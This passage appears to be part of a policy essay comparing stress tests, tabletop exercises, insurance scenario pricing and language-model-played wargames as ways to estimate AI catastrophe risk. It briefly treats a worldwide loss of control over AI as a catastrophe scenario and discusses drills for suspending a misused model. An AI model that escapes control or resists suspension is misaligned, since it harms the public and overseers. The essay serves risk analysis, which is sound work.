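| Output | A quantity, such as a capital ratio of 8% or a backlog of 3,720 | A record of decisions, disputes and unanswered questions |
| Repeatability | The same data and model give the same answer | Another group may decide differently, and so may the same group a month later |
| Treatment of probability | The tester assumes that the shock happens | The organisers assume that the crisis happens, though players may argue about its cause |
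| What counts as failure | The measured quantity crosses a limit | Players cannot decide, decide too late or rely on a plan that does not work |
| Typical error | A precise answer from a wrong or missing assumption | Mistaking what players say for what they would do |

A stress test estimates what would happen in an assumed scenario, though people can easily misread it as a forecast. A result of 8% means that the bank's capital ratio would be 8% if the recession in the scenario happened and the estimates were right. Cyber tests also start from an assumed scenario. In the European Central Bank's test of 109 banks, the scenario was that every preventive measure had failed and an attack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems, according to Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*. The regulator wanted to know how banks would recover, so it did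 not need to estimate how often attackers get in.

A bank that fails a stress test may have to raise capital, which gives it a reason to dispute the scenario, whereas a group that fails a tabletop exercise has found something to fix. For this reason, *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) treats an exercise as successful even if the fictional attacker wins.

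The most serious error in a stress test is measuring the wrong thing. Benjamin points out that Credit Suisse passed many stress tests and that a lack of capital did not cause its failure. Customers lost confidence and withdrew their money. An AI company could similarly have enough reviewers for any plausible number of alerts and still fail because nobody dared to suspend the service. Players in a tabletop exercise are more likely to notice this problem, but they may also exaggerate a danger because the scenario is vivid.

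The methods can overlap. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) specified a market shock and studied how banks and other financial firms would behave. It ran two rounds to see how the firms' combined actions might make the shock worse. For instance, a fund's plan to sell bonds to raise cash may be reasonable on its own, but not if ten other funds have the same plan. The exercise produced figures for sales and prices, but these still depended on what firms said they would do.

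### Why AI catastrophe lacks loss data

Banks can estimate losses from decades of records on defaults, house prices and unemployment. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. The AI incidents of 2026 provide little information about what an attack that killed thousands would cost. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies the same gap for insurers, who need to know how often losses occur and how large they are. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on one for aviation safety. This would help with common incidents but would provide no records of unprecedented catastrophes.

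Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts of frontier AI not only lack figures but also cannot list all the harms to which they would want to assign probabilities. Researchers testing a new drug, by contrast, may not know how often it damages the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to recognise it. AI analysts may also assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, an error known as the Lucretius problem. A company that relied only on the incidents of 2026 would prepare for little besides break-ins during model tests.

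*Dark Speculation* sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Writing scenarios moves events out of the last group, and specialists can then start to estimate what they would cost.

### Pricing attacks that have not happened

Each year the US Treasury describes an invented terrorist attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. The exercise is part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11 and under which the government shares the largest losses with insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government use the same method for AI.

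In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a fuel-laden cargo plane and explode it over data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash, describes the buildings affected and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours. Each insurer then checks which of its customers would claim for property damage, lost business or disability.

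The insurer also works out who would pay. With $1 billion in claims, a $200 million deductible and a 20% share of anything above that, it would pay $360 million and the government would pay the other $640 million. A separate estimate put total losses from an attack on nuclear power plants, with a large release of radioactive material, at more than $240 billion.

Most insurers have had to take part in the government's programme since 2017, and at least 90% of those required to respond do so. An estimated 700 or more responded in 2017, whereas 57 underwriting firms joined the scenario exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in 2023. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that war games about AI, unlike these insurance exercises, do not calculate losses. RAND's players describe a disaster, but nobody with an insurer's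 records and statisticians then works out what it would cost.

The argument is convincing for many kinds of damage. A week without computers costs a hospital about the same whether a person or an AI agent attacked it, so insurers can use what they know from other attacks. An estimate could also help a government decide how much to spend on backups. If the invented attack would cost hospitals $4 billion with their current backups and $1 billion with better ones, the better backups would save $3 billion if the attack happened.

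Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than a terrorist attack and could trigger other catastrophes, whereas the Treasury's 2026 scenario has a definite place and end date. An estimate based on insurance claims would also leave out many uninsured harms, which could be most of the harms in a pandemic or a worldwide loss of control over AI. Insurers could still price one part of such a disaster, such as a week without electricity in three cities.

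They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. The terrorism exercise alone would not do this, because insurers estimate the loss assuming the attack has happened, so even a careful estimate can be very large for an absurd scenario.

The procedure in *Dark Speculation* adds the missing estimate. An agency writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and cost while also watching for real events. The agency combines and publishes the estimates, then writes another scenario. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the expected yearly loss is the average number of events a year multiplied by the average loss from each:

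1/200 × $50 billion = $250 million

If the underwriters thought a $50 billion loss would happen once in 50 years, the expected annual loss would be $1 billion. Better engineering data could narrow the range around the $50 billion estimate, but there is no historical record to show whether such an event happens once in 50 years or once in 200. The cost estimates are therefore likely to be much more reliable than the probabilities, and the agency should publish the two separately.

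The model also assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event and that the agency records it in enough detail to be useful. Governments do not reliably do this, as British councils found with Exercise Alice.

### Whether repeated play can yield numbers

Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to develop advanced AI, is a good test of whether repeating an exercise can produce statistics rather than just stories, because its organisers have run it so often. Players represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play.

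The theft of model weights or secret algorithms was one of the most common events in the game. Companies usually emphasised safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Teams often reached "radically transformative AI" (the game's term) at the same time. Cooperation was difficult, and players usually achieved it only when governments imposed it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report these patterns in words such as "often" and "generally", and they had good reason not to use percentages. An independent interviewer collected the findings from the game's three senior facilitators, so the findings depend on what three people noticed and remembered. Participants also knew more about AI risk in later games, and American players found it hard to switch between playing a Republican and a Democratic president. The organisers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic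 risks as well as explore possible futures, which may have influenced what players thought they should do.

Even exact counts would not show how likely a theft is in the real world. Suppose a theft occurred in 30 of the 43 games, or 70%. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance variation between games, not for the difference between the games and the real world, where stealing model weights may be much harder than announcing an attempt to a facilitator. Running a thousand more games would shrink the margin but not that difference. RAND's repeated runs have the same limitation.

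Counts are more useful for comparing two versions of a game. If the organisers randomly gave half the groups a telephone line to Beijing and those groups reached an agreement twice as often, the line would plausibly be the reason. This would still be evidence about players in a game, but better evidence than a raw percentage.

### Exercises played by language models

Language models can make such comparisons faster. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program in which models can take the parts of the players and the facilitator. In one demonstration, a single model played a tabletop exercise on AI incidents, responding to a randomly drawn incident and a series of injects. The program finished in less than a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more.

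In a second demonstration, models played the leaders of two invented countries that claimed the same province. Hogan and Brennen told some leaders to avoid war at all costs and others to pursue their country's interests even if this required war. They ran each combination 20 times.

| Leaders | Runs that ended in armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Both told to avoid war | 1 of 20 |
| One told to avoid war, one willing to fight | 4 of 20 |
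| Both willing to fight | 14 of 20 |

The difference between 1 and 14 wars is too large to be chance, although the difference between 1 and 4 could easily be. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities. The result shows that the models followed their instructions about how much to want peace, whereas an earlier study had found that models followed instructions badly when playing people with different backgrounds. But real leaders don't receive such instructions. A model also decided what happened after each move, so the 14 wars partly reflect the kind of story it tends to write.

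Running one model a thousand times is also different from consulting a thousand people, because every run shares the same training and tendencies. Researchers could check how much this matters by giving models the roles of the 29 firms in SIMEX 2018 and comparing their decisions with the firms' own. If all 29 models suspended payments at the same moment, the simulation would have failed to reproduce the exercise's most important finding. An exercise with unpublished results would be a better choice, since the models may have been trained on the published SIMEX results.

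These demonstrations date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. A newer model would probably know more about payment systems and write a more believable crisis, but it still might not make the decisions a frightened executive would make. Researchers can check this only by comparing the model's decisions with those of real people.

Models may be more useful as facilitators. Hays and White estimate that a security firm typically charges $30,000 to $50,000 for a tabletop, and note that CISA suggests at least three months of planning. They propose "micro-tabletops", weekly sessions in which one engineer or a small team works through a short scenario with a model. An engineer at an AI company could practise revoking stolen passwords one week and handling a leaked file the next. The engineer would learn little about whether the chief executive would support a shutdown, so the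 company would still need occasional larger exercises.

Hays and White also offer a formula for a team's preparedness. It adds up ratings for skills, knowledge, resources, cohesion, adaptability and experience, then divides by the maximum total. In their example, an established team scores 50 out of 60, or 0.83, and a team with unfamiliar software scores 28, or 0.47. The ratings aren't precise enough to justify the decimals, and none of them measures how the team performed in an exercise. A company would learn more by making 20 unannounced calls and recording how many minutes it takes to reach someone who can suspend the service.

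### How each method supplies the other

A developer could start with hazard analysis, following the steps in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, and consider four ways in which each action could be unsafe. For the decision to suspend a misused AI model, these might be:

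- **Nobody takes the action.** The service stays on while criminals use it against hospitals.
- **Someone takes it wrongly.** The alarm is false, and an ambulance service loses its dispatch software.
- **Someone takes it at the wrong time.** The suspension comes after three days, when the attackers have what they wanted.
- **It lasts for the wrong length of time.** Engineers restore the service before they have closed the criminals' accounts.

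Each could become the scenario for an exercise, and planners can use a calculation to decide which ones to run. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time needed only five months to find defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The paper also suggests that language models could do more of this work, because the method breaks the analysis into fixed steps.

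A reverse stress test can supply the trigger that many players have lacked. In the misuse example, the company knows that its backlog will keep growing if more than 1,280 alerts arrive each day. It could require the duty executive to join a call when the queue reaches 640 alerts, which is half a day's work. The next tabletop would test whether the executive knows what to do on that call.

Exercises can in turn correct the numbers in a stress test. Suppose the company assumed it could suspend the service within 30 minutes, but staff took six hours in a live drill. If criminals are attacking 12 organisations an hour, the estimated number of victims rises from 6 to 72. The company can then compare the benefit of a clearer rule about who decides with the cost of hiring 117 reviewers.

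The Bank of England could do the same with its two cloud scenarios. If firms in the exercise wait four hours before switching to a backup provider, the Bank can use four hours in the stress test instead of a guess. If the calculation shows that wages would not reach accounts by the end of the day, the organisers can begin the next exercise with bank customers asking where their pay is.
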